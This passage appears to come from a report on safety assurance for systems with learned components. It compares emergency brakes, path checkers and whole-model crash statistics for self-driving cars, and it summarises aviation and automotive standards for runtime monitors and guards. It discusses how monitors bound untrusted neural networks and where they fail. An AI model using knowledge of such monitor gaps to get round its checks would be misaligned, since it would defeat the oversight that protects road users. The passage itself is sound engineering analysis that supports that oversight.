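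A path checker can promise much more. It compares each proposed path with everything the learned detector reports, including pedestrians and cars in other lanes, and rejects any path that could lead to a collision. The detector is in the core, so the promise holds only while its errors stay within a stated bound. Suppose the engineer wants evidence that it breaches the bound for fewer than 1 obstacle in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no breach among 30,000 independent obstacles would be

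(1 − 0.0001)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%

If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Testing 30,000 obstacles without a breach therefore supports a rate below about 1 in 10,000. Repeated images of the same obstacle don't count as separate trials, and the result applies only to obstacles like those in the test.

The checker also needs an assumption about what other people will do. If the assumption is that any pedestrian on the pavement may step into the road at any moment, the car must always be able to stop before reaching them. With the nearest pedestrian 10 m ahead, the braking formula limits the car to 9.3 m/s, or 33 km/h. At 3 m the limit is 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h, so the car would have to drive very slowly in a busy street. Designers therefore assume that pedestrians usually stay on the pavement, which means the property no longer covers a child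 who runs into the road.

The last option is to trust the whole driving model and measure how often the car crashes. The guarantee is then a crash rate, such as fewer than one fatal crash in 200 million km. By the same rule, showing this takes about 600 million km of driving without a fatal crash. By August 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven a little over half that distance without a human driver. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 950 million km. Testing for more common crashes takes much less driving. If a type of crash should happen less than once in 2 million km, 6 million km without one is enough.

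| | Emergency brake with its own radar | Path checker with a learned detector | Whole driving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Up to 20 m/s, the car does not hit a stopped vehicle that has been straight ahead since it was 40 m away | The car follows no path that could lead to a collision, while the detector and other road users stay within stated limits | Crashes are rarer than a stated rate in conditions like those already driven |
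| What is trusted | Radar, braking program, brakes and their computer | Detector and its sensors, checker, fallback controller, brakes, steering and the model of other road users | Every part that affects the driving |
| Evidence needed | Analysis or proof of the program, and tests of the radar and brakes | Proof of the checker, plus about 30,000 independent obstacles for a breach rate below 1 in 10,000 | About 600 million km without a fatal crash for a rate below 1 in 200 million km |
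| Ability lost | Little, apart from needless braking | Lower speeds near pedestrians and wider gaps | None |
| What to re-examine after retraining | The limits the program assumes, and how often the brake prevents a crash | The same two things for the checker, and the error bound if the detector has changed | The crash rate |

Retraining the planner can also change the detector if the two share part of a network. The engineer then has to test the error bound again.

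Retraining the planner does not affect the emergency brake's guarantee, but the brake may then stop a smaller share of the hazards, as the monitor did in the simulated driving experiment. A monitor's settings may also depend on the network it watches. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu simulated an aircraft that used a neural network to taxi along a runway from various starting positions and headings. Almost no runs stayed within 30 ft of the centre line, about half stayed within 40 ft, and all stayed within 50 ft. They propose using results like these to set the monitor's thresholds. With a different network, the same 40 ft limit could cause far more or far fewer interventions, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis.

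### Small cores and whole-system evidence

Engineers disagree about which of these boundaries the safety argument should mainly rely on. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for trusting learned parts as little as possible. In their view, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical part behaves, and nobody can have that for a large network. They therefore recommend basing safety on simpler "guards" around the network, preferably in several layers.

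In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy. They think that attempt is intrinsically difficult and usually gives little credible assurance. They also argue that testing is not enough, because engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties.

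The opposing view is that a small core can enforce only weak properties, so most of the evidence for safety has to come from the behaviour of the whole system. If stopped vehicles straight ahead account for a tenth of a car's serious crashes, an emergency brake that prevents all of those still leaves the other nine tenths to the planner. The only direct evidence that the planner prevents them is how the car drives. Waymo's low rate of serious-injury crashes is evidence of this kind. It also reflects how the planner and the monitor affect each other, which engineers can miss when they analyse the two separately.

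Bloomfield and Rushby have a good reply to the charge of weakness. They accept that a guard may need AI to perceive its surroundings, as long as it differs from the system it checks, and they want research on AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Such a guard can protect pedestrians as well as stopped cars. To demonstrate that reliability, however, engineers have to measure the learned guard's errors too, which brings back the problem of evidence. Using a learned guard therefore moves the boundary from the emergency brake to the path checker and gives up part of what made the small core attractive. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this in the longer report, where they treat the two approaches as ends of a spectrum and consider both necessary.

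They also argue that driving statistics describe only the model that was tested and the roads it drove on. A company can send a new model to every car overnight, but collecting enough evidence about fatal crashes may then take years. The emergency brake's guarantee doesn't require this evidence because it doesn't depend on the planner.

Supporters of whole-system evidence can answer that a guarantee also depends on a description of the world, and only driving shows whether that description is right. The description used in the delivery robot's proof, for example, left out wheel slip. Supporters can also count near misses and hard braking, which are much more common than deaths and so show sooner whether a new model is worse. This helps only if the relation between near misses and deaths stays the same, which retraining may change.

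Only whole-system evidence can establish that a car causes less harm on average than a human driver, but a small trusted core protects better against a particular severe failure after an update that nobody has had time to measure. Average rates are especially weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare cases in which the model fails. For an AI agent that makes bank transfers, a hard limit is therefore more important than a good track record. For a car, a sensible design is to keep a simple emergency brake under a well-measured driving model, and to add a path checker where engineers can test its error bound.

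The strict division of authority works best where a trusted calculation can settle the question. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a physics simulation or similar reference decides. They argue that a model's confidence can't replace the check, because it has the same blind spots as the model. On 100 airflow simulations of aircraft shapes new to the system, the share that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. A solver can test whether a simulation has reached a stable solution, but there is no equivalent calculation for whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb in front of a car.

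### What aviation standards require

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns much of the procedure into requirements. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft and lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard calls parts and data assured if there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously, and unassured otherwise. A learned controller may be unassured. The monitor, the switch, the recovery functions (the fallback controllers) and the program that prepares their inputs must all be assured. The rigour they need depends on the harm that a failure of the unassured part could cause.

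ASTM also requires that a recovery function accept only assured data. An input manager must first check any unassured data by testing whether the values are in range and agree with known models of behaviour. These checks can catch a broken sensor, but not a learned detector that misses a lorry, because the empty road it reports is in range and physically possible. To use the path checker under this standard, the designer would still need separate evidence about the detector's misses.

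ASTM uses "coverage" for a range of operating conditions and not for the share of dangerous actions that a monitor stops. The designer finds the conditions D_M in which at least one monitor works and the conditions D_RF in which at least one recovery function works. The system's coverage is

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

and the designer must ensure that nobody uses the system outside it. If the radar works in all weather up to 20 m/s, and the brake can stop the car only on dry roads but up to 30 m/s, the coverage is dry roads up to 20 m/s. With several recovery functions the formula is not enough by itself, because the monitor also has to know which of them will work. ASTM covers this with a separate requirement to select a suitable one.

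The 2021 edition of ASTM's standard lets designers upgrade the unassured part after certification with minimal changes to the approval. This is reasonable for the guarantee, which doesn't depend on that part, but engineers still have to measure the crash rate again. ASTM warns designers not to use monitors to make up for a badly designed function. In its example of ground-collision avoidance, the unassured part is a licensed pilot.

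The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more evidence about the learned part itself, because existing avionics standards assume that developers work from written requirements, whereas a network's behaviour comes from data (Werner, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). EASA therefore developed "learning assurance", which covers how developers choose their data, train a model and test it.

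The agency's rules are still in draft. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, known as NPA 2025-07. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that it planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each branch of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, the agency had published neither its responses nor the second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human user present, with comments due by 12 August.

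In a paper for an aviation conference in September, EASA (2026) argued that assurance effort should match both the risk and how much people rely on the AI system. An AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on them without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This is close to the question in step 2, applied to tools on the ground.

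Grosvenor and colleagues argue that nuclear, aviation and space guidance has converged on putting an independent check around every learned part, though they note that the documents are not one certification regime. They sell a system built on that pattern. EASA's position is broader than they suggest, because it accepts evidence from outside checks but also asks for evidence about the learned part's data and training.

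### What road-vehicle standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of cars, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Parts without a grade need only ordinary quality management (QM). The 2018 edition lets engineers split a grade D requirement between two parts, into D and QM, C and A, or B and B. For the first of our boundaries, engineers could assign grade D to the emergency brake and QM to the planner.

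The split is valid only if each part can meet the original requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. A path checker that shares a detector with the planner fails this test for any hazard that the detector misses. Splitting a requirement also doesn't change the ISO standard's targets for random hardware failures, so it doesn't make unreliable electronics acceptable. The standard mainly concerns malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are inadequate even when they work as designed, such as a detector that misses a lorry when nothing is broken.

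ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned part, manage its data, argue from evidence that the part meets the requirements, and keep monitoring it in use. It therefore applies most directly when the trusted core includes a learned part. ISO issued it as a publicly available specification, a provisional document that has less standing than a full international standard.

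UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) lets the manufacturer choose any of the three boundaries, but requires it to defend that choice in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues give the standard as an example of the move from prescribed methods to arguments about outcomes.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. For the path checker, one indicator could be how often the detector breaches its error bound. If the claim is fewer than 1 breach per 10,000 obstacles and the fleet records 5 per 10,000, the claim is false even if no car has crashed. The manufacturer then has to improve the detector, widen the bound and slow the cars down, or weaken the claim.
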